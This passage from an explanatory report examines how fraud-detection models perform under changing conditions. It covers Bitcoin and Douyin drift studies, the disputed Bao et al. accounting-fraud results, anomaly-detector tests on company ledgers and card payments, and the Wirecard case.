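The average F1 fell from 0.381 in periods 35 to 42 to 0.028 in later periods. Maganti attributes the fall to a smaller share of illicit transactions, because the features of transactions overall hardly drifted and that drift correlated only weakly with F1 (r = −0.233).

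A fall in the share of transactions that are illicit can by itself sharply lower a model's F1 score. If a model always catches 60% of illicit transactions and wrongly flags 5% of licit ones, its F1 is 0.60 when 11% of transactions are illicit and 0.07 when 0.3% are. A fall in F1 or precision therefore does not by itself show that the model was given unfamiliar cases.

In this example, however, recall stays at 60% throughout, and F1 returns to about 0.61 once the illicit share is back at 11.8%. The Bitcoin model's recall more than halved between periods 35 and 42, before the illicit share collapsed, and its F1 did not recover. Recall then fell from 36% in period 42 to 4% in period 49, even though the illicit share was slightly higher in period 49. Only 2% of the transactions that the model flagged in period 49 were illicit, a lower share than random selection would have found.

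The study's own figures show that the model ranked transactions no better than chance in the late periods, although Maganti also describes the collapse as a threshold problem, meaning that the model still ranked transactions usefully but its threshold was set wrong. Average precision, which measures ranking quality without any threshold, fell from 0.483 to 0.031. A random ranking scores roughly the illicit share, which was about 0.04 in those periods. Even the best threshold chosen with hindsight gave an F1 of only 0.068.

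So the illicit transactions themselves had probably changed, as well as their share. An analyst can use Bayes' theorem to correct the scores for a lower share, but detecting new kinds of fraud requires new labelled examples, and period 46 had only three.

The paper's exact numbers deserve caution because it has several internal problems. With three illicit transactions in period 46, recall in a single run can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so the reported average of 1.3% over ten runs is impossible. The scores by period are also much too low to be consistent with the overall score of 0.689, and probably come from a weaker version of the model. The transactions listed by period total 14,650, but the paper gives 16,670 for the whole test. Maganti also used the F1 score on the test periods to decide when to stop training the neural networks, which probably inflated their scores.

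### A gradual decline on live streams

Qiao and colleagues trained models to detect malicious streams on Douyin, using streams from 20 May to 3 June 2025. The best existing model's average precision fell from 0.768 on streams from mid-June to 0.705 on streams from late September. To catch 90% of the malicious streams, it had to flag 12.6% of the harmless ones in June and 17.1% in September. A change in the base rate cannot explain this decline, because the tests used a fixed ratio of one malicious stream to ten harmless ones. A second model, trained on data from early June and tested in October, declined by a similar amount.

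The researchers attribute this to changes in how swindlers present their schemes. A swindler who wants to lure viewers to an outside website may offer them a lottery prize one month and a job the next. This explanation is plausible, but the test does not rule out others. The September streams also had more users on average than the June ones, and the audience or the season may have affected the results.

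Retraining the older model raised its average precision on the October streams from 0.686 to 0.730 and took 21.8 hours of computing. Qiao and colleagues call the retrained version an oracle, presumably because a live system would not yet have had the labels. Their own method, which tries to separate a swindler's aim from the way it is presented, reached 0.729 without retraining, but it too did worse on later streams than on earlier ones.

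The decline was much smaller on Douyin than on Bitcoin. Swindlers on Douyin were varying familiar schemes, so a model trained on the old versions could still detect many of the new ones.

### One fraud in both the training data and the test

Tests can also overstate how well a model finds new fraud. The clearest example is a dispute over a 2020 article in the *Journal of Accounting Research* by Yang Bao, Bin Ke and three colleagues. They trained a model called RUSBoost, which combines many decision trees, on 28 figures from companies' annual accounts. The data covered 146,045 firm-years (one company in one year). Of these, 964 (about 0.7%) were fraudulent according to enforcement releases from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

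The researchers tested the model on each year from 2003 to 2008, training it only on data from at least two years earlier. For 2003, they used 1991 to 2001. RUSBoost found 16 frauds among the 1% of companies it scored highest, and an older logistic regression found nine. In their summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2020), the researchers also reported NDCG@k, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a model places frauds nearer the top of its list. RUSBoost scored 0.049 and the logistic regression 0.028.

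Accounting frauds often last for several years. If a company cheated from 2000 to 2004, the model would have trained on its 2000 and 2001 accounts, labelled fraudulent, before scoring its 2003 accounts. A company's accounts tend to look alike from one year to the next, so the model could flag the 2003 accounts correctly by recognising the company, without learning anything that would help it detect fraud at other companies.

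Bao and colleagues knew about this problem. They said that whenever a fraud spanned both periods, they changed its labels in the training data from fraudulent to legitimate. Their program found these frauds by matching identification numbers. But Walker (2021), in *Critique of an Article on Machine Learning*, found that 17 of the 413 frauds had two numbers each, because the researchers had assigned a new number after a gap in the data. The car-parts maker Delphi, whose fraud ran from 2000 to 2004, was number 25041 in the training data and 25042 in the test data. The program found no match, so Delphi's earlier years stayed labeled as fraud in the training data.

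Ten of the 16 hits came from these 17 frauds. When Walker restored the original numbers and reran the same program, RUSBoost found nine frauds, no more than the article had reported for the logistic regression.

Bao, Ke and colleagues (2021) replied in *A Response to “Critique of an Article on Machine Learning”* that neither this issue nor another Walker raised, about missing values, changed their conclusions. They also argued that Walker should have adjusted the number of trees after changing the training labels. Walker (2021) reported in *Rejoinder to the Critique of an Article on Machine Learning* that their adjusted model found ten frauds and that its NDCG@k was now lower than the logistic regression's.

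In a 2022 erratum, Bao and colleagues acknowledged an error that had overstated the model's performance. *Should Bao et al. (2020) be retracted?* (Gow, 2022) shows the erratum's figures beside the original ones.

| Version | Frauds found by RUSBoost | Frauds found by logistic regression | NDCG@k, RUSBoost | NDCG@k, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original article, 2020 | 16 | 9 | 0.049 | 0.028 |
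| Walker, original data run again | 15 | – | – | – |
| Walker, original numbers restored | 9 | – | – | – |
| Authors' reply, 2021 | 10 | – | 0.0237 | 0.0273 |
| Erratum, 2022 | 10 | 8 | 0.0237 | 0.0273 |
| Walker's correction of the erratum | 8 | 8 | – | – |

RUSBoost went from leading by 75% on NDCG@k, which scores only the top k results, to trailing by 13%. It kept a small lead on AUC, with 0.723 compared with about 0.67 for the logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random fraudulent firm-year above a random honest one, so it covers the whole list, but an investigator who can examine only 1% of companies cares much more about the top.

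The erratum blamed a coding error. Walker (2022) objected in *Erroneous Erratum to Accounting Fraud Article* that the program was fine and the problem was in the data, where somebody had assigned the second numbers without disclosing it. Gow doubts this was an accident, since the authors had defended the approach a year earlier. He argues that the article should be retracted and perhaps replaced with a corrected version.

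At Walker's request, the journal investigated and sent him a report in June 2023, which Klein (2023) describes in *Journal of Accounting Research's Report on Its Own Research-Misconduct Investigation*. Two reviewers judged that the evidence did not definitively establish misconduct, and the senior editors agreed and closed the case. Klein complains that the report never examined how the second numbers came about, but he does not accuse the researchers of misconduct. He is hardly neutral, since he edits the journal that published Walker's critiques. The *Journal of Accounting Research* had not published the report when he wrote.

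The corrected figures remove the main evidence that RUSBoost finds more fraud than the older method, but the model still does better than random selection. Of the about 355 firm-years it flagged over the six years, nine or ten were frauds. At the overall base rate, a random selection of that size would have contained two or three.

The corrected test may be too harsh. When the program relabels Delphi's early years as legitimate, it trains the model to classify Delphi as honest, and the test then penalises the model for doing so. Leaving Delphi out of the training data would be fairer, but neither side in the dispute seems to have reported results for that version.

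Gow raises another problem, which affects every row of the table. The SEC published its release on Delphi in 2006, so nobody screening accounts for 2003 could have used that label. The SEC's release comes about five years after an accounting fraud, on average. Bao and colleagues left a gap of only two years because frauds first become public after about 24 months, but their labels come from the SEC's releases. Gow reckons that with a five-year gap, the test could not begin before 2006. In Walker's corrected run, RUSBoost found only one fraud from 2006 onwards.

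The labels are also incomplete. Gow could not find an enforcement release directed at Enron, possibly because the company went bankrupt so soon after the fraud came to light. If a model flagged Enron's accounts, that might not count as a correct detection.

### What a fair test needs

A test of whether a model can find new fraud should use cases from a later period than the training data, and the training data should contain only the labels that were available at the time. If fraud takes five years to confirm, the newest labeled cases will be about five years old. Researchers should report results separately for each period, with the base rate and recall, because an average over the Bitcoin test would have hidden the collapse. They should also finish adjusting the model before they look at the test results.

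A model should be tested only on companies, customers or claimants that do not appear in its training data, because success on companies with a known history of fraud does not show how well it will do on others. A bank may also want a system that recognises known offenders, and it can test for that separately.

Test data from a later period and new companies may still contain mostly familiar schemes. If 980 of 1,000 frauds in a test are of known types and 20 are new, a model that catches 900 of the known ones and none of the new ones has a recall of 90%. To measure performance on new types, researchers can remove every example of one type from the training data, such as all frauds that use shell companies, and see how many of them the model then finds within its review budget. They would repeat this and report the recall for each type. The Bitcoin data can't be used this way because their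 labels distinguish only illicit from licit.

The test has to remove the shell-company frauds from the training data entirely. If it removes only their fraud labels and leaves them in as legitimate payments, the model learns that such payments are honest, as it did with Delphi. Even then, the test is probably somewhat easier than reality. Nobody can choose features to catch a kind of fraud that does not exist yet, but whoever chose this model's features already knew about shell companies and may have included the supplier's age or address to catch them.

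## Can anomaly detectors find fraud that nobody has labelled?

An anomaly detector needs no examples of fraud, so it might catch what a supervised classifier misses. If it describes honest behaviour well enough, any new kind of fraud should stand out. Thimonier, Popineau and colleagues (2023) set out this argument in *Comparative Evaluation of Anomaly Detection Methods for Fraud Detection* before testing it on card payments. They also noted that the argument assumes fraud changes over time but honest behaviour does not.

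The argument also depends on two more assumptions. Fraud has to differ from honest business in the fields that the system records, and few honest cases can look just as odd, because reviewing them uses up budget that could go to reviewing frauds. Tests of these detectors give reasons to doubt all three assumptions.

### What each kind of detector counts as unusual

An isolation forest splits the records at random, for instance into payments above and below €7,300, and keeps splitting until each record is alone. Odd records need fewer splits. The usual score is 2^(−h/c), where h is the average number of splits a record needs and c is the expected average for a dataset of that size. A record that needs the expected number of splits scores 0.5, and one that needs a quarter of that number scores 0.84.

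A nearest-neighbour detector measures how far a record is from, say, the fifth most similar record. Per-field detectors check how rare each value is within its own field and add up the results. Reconstruction models compress and rebuild each record, and make a large error when the record breaks a pattern that most others follow. Principal component analysis (PCA) does this using straight-line relationships between fields, while an autoencoder, a type of neural network, can learn more complicated ones.

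These definitions can give opposite results for the same posting. Suppose a company's ledger has 1,000 postings, each with two fields, user and account. Anna books purchases and the monthly rent, and Ben books sales. One posting is a false sale that Anna booked. A simple per-field detector finds the share of all postings that were booked by the same user and the share that are in the same account, then multiplies the two. The lower the result, the stranger the posting. The nearest-neighbour detector counts the fields in which a posting differs from its fifth-nearest neighbour, so a high count means a strange posting.

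| Posting | Number | Per-field result | Distance to fifth neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, purchases | 600 | 0.613 × 0.600 = 0.368 | 0 |
| Ben, sales | 387 | 0.387 × 0.388 = 0.150 | 0 |
| Anna, rent | 12 | 0.613 × 0.012 = 0.007 | 0 |
| Anna, sales | 1 | 0.613 × 0.388 = 0.238 | 1 |

The nearest-neighbour detector ranks the false sale first. The per-field detector ranks it 400th, behind the 12 rent payments and all of Ben's sales, because Anna and the sales account each appear often and only their combination is unusual.

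The nearest-neighbour detector can also miss repeated fraud, because a thief who makes the same odd posting every week gradually makes it typical. If Anna had booked six identical false sales, each would have five identical neighbours and a distance of zero. Repeated postings are common in real ledgers. In the four company ledgers that Gronewald and colleagues studied, between 3.9% and 19.8% of postings matched an earlier one in all ten features.

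### Two limits that a better model cannot remove

Many detectors flag records in sparse regions, where there are few similar cases. But which regions are sparse depends on how the data is represented. Suppose half of a company's payments are between €1 and €100 and the other half between €100 and €10,000. Per euro, the lower range is 100 times as dense as the upper one, so a detector would treat the larger payments as unusual. On a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the amount by ten, both ranges are two steps wide and equally dense on average, so the same payments would no longer look unusual.

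The general rule for changing from a scale x to a scale y is:

density on scale y = density on scale x × |dx/dy|

Converting a payment of x euros to y = log₁₀(x) multiplies its density by about 2.3x, a factor 100 times larger for a €5,000 payment than for a €50 one. Le Lan and Dinh (2021) showed in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even with a flawless density estimate, rewriting the data without losing any information can change which cases have low density. An accountant may have good reasons to prefer the logarithmic scale, but choosing it involves a judgement about which payments are suspicious, so the detector is less neutral than it seems.

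Anomaly detectors also miss fraud that looks like honest activity. If a detector flags 1% of honest payments, it will never flag a fraudster whose payments resemble the other 99%. Fang and colleagues (2022) studied this kind of problem in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* They proved that no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar cases reliably if those cases may come from any distribution, including one that overlaps with the familiar cases. They also described narrower conditions under which learning is possible. A detector can therefore be useful against some kinds of anomaly, but someone has to find out which ones.

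### Planted anomalies in four company ledgers

Gronewald and colleagues tested this by planting anomalies in four real ledgers. They altered 1.5% of the postings, each in one of five ways.

| Anomaly type | What the researchers changed | Number in the largest ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme amount | Amount set far above the usual range | 1,680 |
| Extreme payment period | Payment period set far above the usual range | 840 |
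| Unseen contra account | Account on the other side of the posting replaced by a new one | 336 |
| Unseen account | Main account replaced by a new one | 336 |
| Unusual account pair | Two existing accounts combined for the first time | 1,008 |

They then counted the planted anomalies among each detector's 100 highest-ranked postings and averaged the counts over five runs. Random selection would find 1.5. The "other" column below shows the best result among an isolation forest, a local-density detector and two per-field detectors. The last column shows results for boosted trees, a supervised classifier that the researchers trained on the labels for comparison.

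| Postings in ledger | Planted | Nearest neighbour | PCA | Autoencoder | Best other | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,461 | 52 | 40 | 32 | 38 | 8 | 40 |
| 5,080 | 76 | 29 | 15 | 22 | 3 | 56 |
| 17,505 | 263 | 42 | 22 | 23 | 8 | 97 |
| 279,975 | 4,200 | 34 | 98 | 98 | 11 | 99 |

On the largest ledger, PCA, the autoencoder and the variational autoencoder each had 98 anomalies among their 100 top-ranked entries, but at least 95.8 of the 98 were postings to an unseen account. An auditor who worked through any of these lists would have learned almost nothing about the other four types of anomaly. A simple query for accounts with only one posting would have found the same unseen-account postings without machine learning.

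Ordinary precision cannot reveal this, so the researchers introduced a measure called fair-share type recall. It divides the review budget equally among the anomaly types, and if a type has fewer anomalies than its share, the leftover places go to the other types. Each type's share is its cap, and hits beyond the cap earn nothing:

fair-share type recall = average over types of min(hits, cap) / cap

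In the paper's example, an auditor can review 100 postings, and the four anomaly types contain 10, 30, 200 and 400 anomalies. An equal split would give each type 25 places, but the smallest type has only 10 anomalies, so its cap is 10 and the other three types split the remaining 90 places, for a cap of 30 each. If all 100 reviewed postings are anomalies of the largest type, that type scores 30/30 and the others score zero, so the average is 0.25. A list that fills all four caps also contains 100 anomalies, but it scores 1.

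The largest company ledger had five types, so each cap was 20. The three detectors with 98 hits had fair-share scores between 0.200 and 0.226, while the nearest-neighbour detector had only 34 hits but scored between 0.284 and 0.344. The scores are given as ranges because the researchers had kept only rounded averages. On three of the four ledgers, the detector with the most hits did not have the highest fair-share score.

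The importance of this reversal is debatable. A plain average of recall across the types would have left the three detectors on top, and when the researchers gave the types 300 random sets of weights, the reversal was certain in only 63% of them. The lower parts of the rankings were also of some use. The autoencoder's average precision on the largest ledger was 0.35, compared with 0.22 for the nearest-neighbour detector. Unseen accounts made up 8% of the planted anomalies, so they can have contributed at most 0.08 of that 0.35. An auditor who removed the unseen accounts with a query and read on might have found plenty of anomalies of other types. The more solid finding is that a hit rate of 98% was a very poor guide to what the list contained.

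### How the encoding decides what a model finds

PCA and the autoencoders found nearly as many unseen accounts as the budget allowed, but every detector missed most unseen contra accounts. The best recall for that type was 15% on the smallest ledger and 5% or less on the others. The two changes are almost the same to an accountant, but the researchers converted the two kinds of account into numbers differently.

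The main account was one-hot encoded, meaning that each account has its own column, with a 1 for postings that use it and a 0 for all others. A new account's column has a single 1. The PCA detector first rescales every column to the same variance. In a ledger of 279,975 postings, this turns the single 1 into about 529, the square root of the number of postings, and few other values in the ledger are that extreme.

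The largest ledger had 24 main accounts but 12,359 contra accounts, so giving each contra account its own column would have been unwieldy. The researchers gave columns to the 20 most common contra accounts and recorded how often each contra account occurred. An unseen contra account therefore appeared only as one with a frequency of 1. Many legitimate contra accounts probably also occur only once or twice a year, so that frequency would hardly have stood out.

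An autoencoder that represented the main account with learned numerical codes instead of separate columns found at most 20% of the unseen accounts. The problem that Le Lan and Dinh described in theory therefore has a large practical effect. An audit team needs to know how a detector encodes the account field before relying on it to find postings to new accounts.

### Wages, rent and other rare entries

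The researchers also tested the detectors on a public synthetic ledger of a fictional garden-tool company. The program that generated the ledger marked 850 of its 102,429 journal entries as anomalies, of eight types. When PCA, both standard autoencoders and the two per-field detectors ranked the entries for review, 96 to 99 of each detector's top 100 were legitimate entries on rarely used accounts, such as wages, rent and utilities. Only 577 normal entries in the whole ledger used these accounts.

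The nearest-neighbour detector found 17 anomalies in its first 100 entries and 215 in its first 1,000, but those 215 covered only six of the eight types. One of the per-field detectors found just 67 anomalies in its first 1,000 entries, yet they covered seven types, so finding more anomalies did not always mean finding more types.

The hardest type was the cross-linked clearing. In bookkeeping, one entry clears another by settling it, as a payment settles an invoice. In a cross-linked clearing, the payment refers to an unrelated transaction. There were 20 of these, and the nearest-neighbour detector ranked the highest of them 4,641st. A random ordering would put the highest at about position 4,900 on average, so the detector was essentially no better than chance at finding them.

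The two per-field detectors reached their first cross-linked clearings at ranks 703 and 1,103. The paper counts this in their favour, but it could easily be luck. A random ordering would include at least one of the 20 cross-linked clearings by rank 703 about 13% of the time, and by rank 1,103 about 20% of the time. Neither detector found more than one in its first 1,000 entries.

Labels did not help much here. The supervised boosted trees found 79% of the unusual weekend entries in their first 1,000 but none of the cross-linked clearings. They also scored one row at a time, and the payment and the invoice can each look ordinary alone. When the researchers instead compared every clearing entry with the entry it settled, counting differences in user, text and amount, all 20 cross-linked clearings came up within the first 1,000. The researchers devised this check after they knew what they were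 looking for, so its success rate isn't a fair estimate of how it would do on a new ledger, but it does show that the missing information was in the link between entries.

### What happened when a reviewer gave feedback

An auditor's verdicts on flagged entries are labels, so a model can be retrained on them to try to improve the ranking. Gronewald and colleagues simulated this on the synthetic ledger. A reviewer who was always right checked the 25 top-ranked entries, they retrained the model on the verdicts, and the reviewer checked the next 25, until the total reached 100. Retraining pulls honest and unreviewed entries towards a central point and pushes confirmed anomalies away from it. Distance from that point becomes the new score, so entries that resemble a confirmed anomaly move up the list.

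In a control test, the researchers retrained the model the same way but without the verdicts. They ran each version three times with different random starting points.

| Run | Original list | Retrained with verdicts | Retrained without verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 anomalies, 2 types | 71 anomalies, 3 types | 61 anomalies, 3 types |
| 2 | 37 anomalies, 3 types | 64 anomalies, 3 types | 35 anomalies, 3 types |
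| 3 | 64 anomalies, 3 types | 70 anomalies, 3 types | 25 anomalies, 4 types |
| Average | 40.0 anomalies, 2.7 types | 68.3 anomalies, 3.0 types | 40.3 anomalies, 3.3 types |

The reviewer's verdicts raised the average number of anomalies found by about 28 but hardly changed the number of types found. In each run, a single type made up most of the hits: 60 of 71, 58 of 64 and 55 of 70. Four of the eight types, including cross-linked clearings, appeared in none of the lists. The model had ranked these types too low for the reviewer to confirm any examples, so it had none to learn from.

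In the third run, such feedback removed most of the entries with unusually high amounts from the auditor's list. The list originally contained 46 of these entries and 15 involving a rarely used "shadow" bank account. After feedback, the counts were 9 and 55, and the total rose only slightly.

Three runs on one ledger are weak evidence that feedback narrows the search. In the first run, the original list was already more concentrated, with 18 of its 19 anomalies of one type. The difference between 3.0 and 3.3 types comes from one extra type in one run. The test does show that 28 more hits came with almost no gain in variety. The same method also increased the number of hits on all four company ledgers, but the researchers didn't record the types of those hits.

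### Planted anomalies are not proven fraud

None of the anomalies in this study is a known fraud. The researchers created those in the company ledgers by altering postings, and a program generated the entire public ledger, which comes from the first author's research group. Any real fraud in the company ledgers counted as honest, so flagging it would have lowered a detector's score.

The planted anomalies may also have been easier to find than real fraud. Each of the 336 unseen accounts in the largest ledger appeared in only one posting, whereas a thief with a sham account would more likely use it repeatedly. With 50 postings to the same new account, the rescaled value that was so extreme for PCA would fall from 529 to about 75. The public ledger had a similar case, in which 60 anomalies shared the shadow bank account. PCA ranked all 60 within the first 1,000 entries but only one in the first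 100, because wages and rent ranked higher.

Fraudsters can also choose less extreme amounts. The nearest-neighbour detector did worse when the planted amounts and payment periods were less extreme. With anomalies in 3% of postings, its hits in the first 100 fell from 83 to 47 on one ledger and from 63 to 39 on another. Even the least extreme planted amounts were as large as the top 0.1% of the ledger, and a careful embezzler would avoid amounts that large.

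### An older test on real card fraud

The 2023 study by Thimonier and colleagues used real frauds in online card payments from a major French bank. The researchers trained eight anomaly detectors on honest payments from 2018 and 2019 and compared them with boosted trees trained on both honest and fraudulent payments from the same period. They tested all the models on other payments from those years and then on payments from 2020 and 2021, separately for two countries. The detectors had some help from labels, which the researchers used to remove known frauds from the training data.

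The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, in percent. As with average precision, a random ranking scores roughly the base rate of fraud.

| Model | Country A, 2018–19 | Country A, 2020–21 | Country B, 2018–19 | Country B, 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 18.74 | 0.31 | 34.84 | 2.68 |
| Best anomaly detector | 0.81 | 0.25 | 1.58 | 1.03 |

The supervised model lost most of its advantage in the later period, as the earlier discussion of new fraud suggests it would. The researchers conclude that the anomaly detectors were more resilient. The detectors did decline less, but their scores had very little room to fall. The bank keeps its fraud rate confidential, but detectors that ranked payments about as well as chance scored around 0.15 in country A in the later period. The best anomaly detector and the boosted trees therefore both did somewhat better than chance.

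The shift in this test was real, and it affected honest customers too. The researchers point to changes in online shopping during the Covid-19 pandemic. If everybody's behaviour changes, a description of normal payments from 2018 goes out of date, and the detector starts to measure how typical a payment is of 2020. The two periods' data also came from separately assembled datasets, so some of the difference may be due to data collection.

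Thimonier and colleagues then checked whether a detector could at least catch frauds that the boosted trees missed. For country A, the trees and a per-field detector both caught the same 27% or so of the frauds. The trees alone caught another 20.41%, and the detector alone caught another 3.28%. The researchers concluded that combining the two methods might achieve little.

The conclusion may be too pessimistic. On those figures, adding the detector would raise recall from about 47% to 50%, which a bank might want if the extra alerts were few. But the paper does not report how many honest payments the detector flagged to reach that recall. The number must have been large, because in the main comparison, where each model flagged as many payments as there were frauds, the detector caught less than 1% of the frauds.

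### Do combined systems do better?

Two papers from 2026 report gains from combining methods. In one, *Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data*, Gronewald, Rombach and colleagues combined four standard audit rules with several detectors on a synthetic ledger of 51,076 entries, including 573 planted anomalies. The isolation forest found the most anomalies.

| Method | Entries flagged | Anomalies found | Precision |
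|---|---|---|---|
| Audit rules | 10,592 | 573 | 5% |
| Isolation forest | 6,100 | 554 | 9% |
| Flagged by both | 1,768 | 554 | 31% |
| Isolation forest with rule results as features | 2,454 | 573 | 23% |

Keeping only the entries that both the rules and the isolation forest flagged reduced the auditor's reading by 83% compared with the rules alone, but missed 19 anomalies. The researchers had planted every anomaly among entries that the rules already flagged, so requiring a rule to flag the entry too removed false alerts without losing any anomaly that the isolation forest had found. A new kind of fraud might break none of the rules, and the combined system would then discard it even if the isolation forest ranked it first. The test therefore supports the method as a way to shorten a list of entries flagged for known warning signs, but it provides no evidence about unfamiliar fraud. The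 researchers themselves doubt how well the results would carry over to real ledgers.

*ChequeMark* takes a weighted average of three scores, from a supervised classifier, an isolation forest and a graph network. Of 3,418 business clients, 88 were fraudulent, and each system tested flagged about 103 clients. On ordinary test data, the combined system and the classifier alone each caught 83 frauds. On data with more new accounts, the combined system caught 80 and the classifier 79.

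The reported gain in robustness therefore amounts to one fraud. The clients were synthetic, and the researchers acknowledge that decision trees may learn the rules that generated them. The test introduced no new fraud scheme. The researchers also used results on the ordinary test data to choose the weights. The isolation forest alone had the most encouraging result, catching 14 frauds on the ordinary data and 21 on the shifted data, but hardly any of this improvement carried over to the combined score.

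This may be because *ChequeMark* weights each model in proportion to how well it ranks labelled frauds, which favours the classifier. Suppose the classifier has a ranking score of 0.9 and the other two models have 0.1 each, so that the weights are about 0.82, 0.09 and 0.09. A client with a new kind of fraud gets the maximum score of 1 from the anomaly detector but only 0.05 from each of the other models, for a combined score of 0.14. A client who looks moderately like past fraudsters, with 0.6 from the classifier and 0.05 from each of the others, gets 0.50 and goes to the front of the queue.

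A bank could avoid this by flagging any client that either model ranks highly. This keeps the unusual cases but adds the isolation forest's false alerts to the classifier's. If the bank used a weighted average instead, it would have to give the anomaly score more weight than that score's record on labelled fraud justifies.

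## Can a system catch fraud whose records look normal?

An anomaly detector can't find fraud when the false records resemble ordinary business. A system can still catch the fraud if it has something reliable to compare the records with. Suppose a company's ledger shows €5 million in a bank account that holds €50,000. If the auditor has the bank's own statement, a simple program can compare the two figures and flag the difference, however ordinary the ledger entry looks. But if someone has also forged a statement for €5 million, the figures will match and the program won't flag anything.

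A document is strong evidence only if it would be hard to obtain for a false balance. In terms of odds:

odds that the balance is real, given the document = odds before × P(document | real balance) / P(document | false balance)

Suppose an auditor starts with odds of 99 to 1 that a balance is real. The company hands over a statement, which it could do for 98% of real balances and 95% of false ones, so the odds rise only to about 102 to 1. If the bank instead confirms the balance directly to the auditor, and would do so for 98% of real balances but only 2% of false ones, the odds rise to 4,851 to 1.

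### Wirecard's missing money

Wirecard was a payments company in Germany's DAX 30 share index. It said that in countries where it had no licence, partner companies processed card payments on its behalf and paid its share of the fees into trust accounts. Citadelle, a Singapore firm, supposedly ran these accounts as trustee at a local bank, OCBC. Letters in Citadelle's name confirmed their balances. Munich Regional Court I's *Final judgement* (2022) gives the confirmed balances and the real ones.

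| | End of 2017 | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| All trust balances, according to the letters | €712.9 million | €1,026.3 million |
| All the trustee's accounts at OCBC, actual | about €1.5 million | about €2 million |
| Account ending in 0001, according to the letters | €327.5 million | €305.5 million |
| Account ending in 0001, actual | S$2.38 million | S$2.96 million |

The court declared Wirecard's accounts for both years void. Markus Braun, the former chief executive, appealed, and in the Munich Higher Regional Court's *Indicative Order* (2023) the judges announced that they intended to dismiss the appeal. They calculated that the missing money equalled about 37% of the company's balance sheet total in 2017 and 41% in 2018. (They put the 2018 balances at about €975 million, probably because they left out €50 million for which the letters named no account.)

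Wirecard's side also cited evidence besides the letters. It told the court that the partners' quarterly statements agreed with the trustee's confirmations, and that Citadelle had paid €36 million and €50 million to other Wirecard companies in 2017 and 2018. It also said that the auditors had seen OCBC statements at a meeting in March 2019. If all this is true, a program comparing the documents would have found agreement almost everywhere. But agreement between two documents is weak evidence if the same people could have arranged both, and payments of €86 million do not show that another billion was held in Singapore.

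Press allegations led Wirecard's supervisory board to commission a special review from the accounting firm KPMG. Fortune (2020) reported that by then Wirecard said the money had moved to the Philippines, and that its auditor, EY, saw account statements from there too. KPMG could not confirm that the money existed, and OCBC said neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever had an escrow account with it. On 22 June 2020 Wirecard announced that €1.9 billion was missing, according to ESMA, the EU's securities regulator.

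The insolvency administrator later took OCBC to court in Singapore and obtained the account's statements back to 2006. They showed that the account had never held anything close to the confirmed sums. One partner, Senjo, had paid in a total of S$49,378 between September 2016 and April 2020.

Neither Munich court decided whether the letters were forgeries or genuine letters with false contents. The difference matters because software that looks for signs of forgery would pass a letter that a dishonest trustee had signed. The courts also left open whether the money had ever existed. In the criminal trial, the presiding judge said in September 2026 that there was no sign the partner business was real, according to finanzen.at's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026). Braun denies the charges and maintains that the business was real and that others diverted its profits without his knowledge. The court expects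 to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, according to Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026).

### What Wirecard's ledger could have shown

Investigators for a parliamentary inquiry read EY's audit files. Their report, Rödl & Partner's *Bericht über die Ergebnisse des Ermittlungsauftrags* (2021), explains that Wirecard based its revenue entries on figures that its business partners supplied every quarter. The partners' invoices had no numbers or signatures, so nobody could match an invoice to a payment into the trust accounts.

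The partner business brought in about half of Wirecard's revenue in 2015, so its entries would have helped define what an anomaly detector treated as typical. A search of the documents could have found warning signs, such as the missing invoice numbers, but a real business with poor paperwork could have produced the same documents. The money could also have been missing even if the paperwork was perfect. Analysis of the records could have given the auditors a reason to ask OCBC about the balances, but it could not have shown whether the balances were real.

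The auditors had noticed several oddities. They first concluded in their working papers that the trust money did not count as cash, but later reversed this because Wirecard could supposedly replace the money with a bank guarantee. Rödl & Partner found no evidence in the files that Wirecard could get one. The written contracts also did not clearly support the way Wirecard booked its partner revenue, but the auditors accepted this accounting largely on information from the management board. They also interviewed managers about the business, including Oliver Bellenhaus, who is now a defendant and has confirmed the main charges.

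A better detector might therefore have only given management one more question to answer. The German Auditor Oversight Body (2023) found breaches of professional duty in the audits for 2016 to 2018. It fined EY €500,000 and banned the firm for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other public-interest entities. EY dropped its appeal in 2024 but said it did not agree with all of the findings (The Irish Times, 2024).

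Software might have done better with data from outside the company. The insolvency administrator argued that OCBC's published accounts showed foreign-currency deposits equal to only about half the alleged trust money. Braun disputed that this proved anything, and the courts did not base their decisions on it. If the administrator was right, comparing the alleged sum with those accounts could have exposed the contradiction years earlier.

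### How fraudsters' adaptation makes training data out of date

When an organisation introduces a check, some fraudsters give up, some get caught, and others change whatever the check measures. The remaining frauds therefore differ from those in the training data, even if nobody has invented a new scheme.

Suppose that 60% of the false invoices in a company's past data lacked a tax number, compared with 2% of the honest ones. A model trained on this data multiplies the odds of fraud by 30 when the tax number is missing. When the number is present, the model multiplies the odds by 0.40/0.98, or about 0.41.

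The company then starts to reject invoices without a tax number, and soon only 2% of false invoices lack one, the same share as for honest invoices. A tax number no longer helps distinguish false invoices from honest ones, but the model still cuts its estimated odds of fraud by more than half whenever one is present. Most false invoices now get a lower fraud score because fraudsters have started including a tax number.

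Retraining would correct this only if the company had labelled examples of false invoices with tax numbers, and selective labels make those scarce. The old check may still be worth keeping, because the crude false invoices could come back without it, but it will find less fraud now than its past results suggest.

As fraudsters adapt, some features stop being useful sooner than others. A fraudster controls the wording and layout of a false invoice and can change them with almost no effort. The records of an honest bank or customer are much harder to influence, so checking the invoice against them should stay useful for longer.

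### Receipts and documents made with AI

Generative AI makes convincing false documents easier to produce. It may therefore have its largest effect on small frauds, such as false expense claims, where a careful forgery used to take more effort than it was worth.

Published figures do not show how common such documents are. City AM's *AI-enhanced deception* cites a study by SAP Concur, which makes expense software, that found Google searches for "AI receipts" rose by 340% between September and November 2025. The article does not give the starting number of searches, and the people searching may have included worried finance managers and journalists as well as fraudsters.

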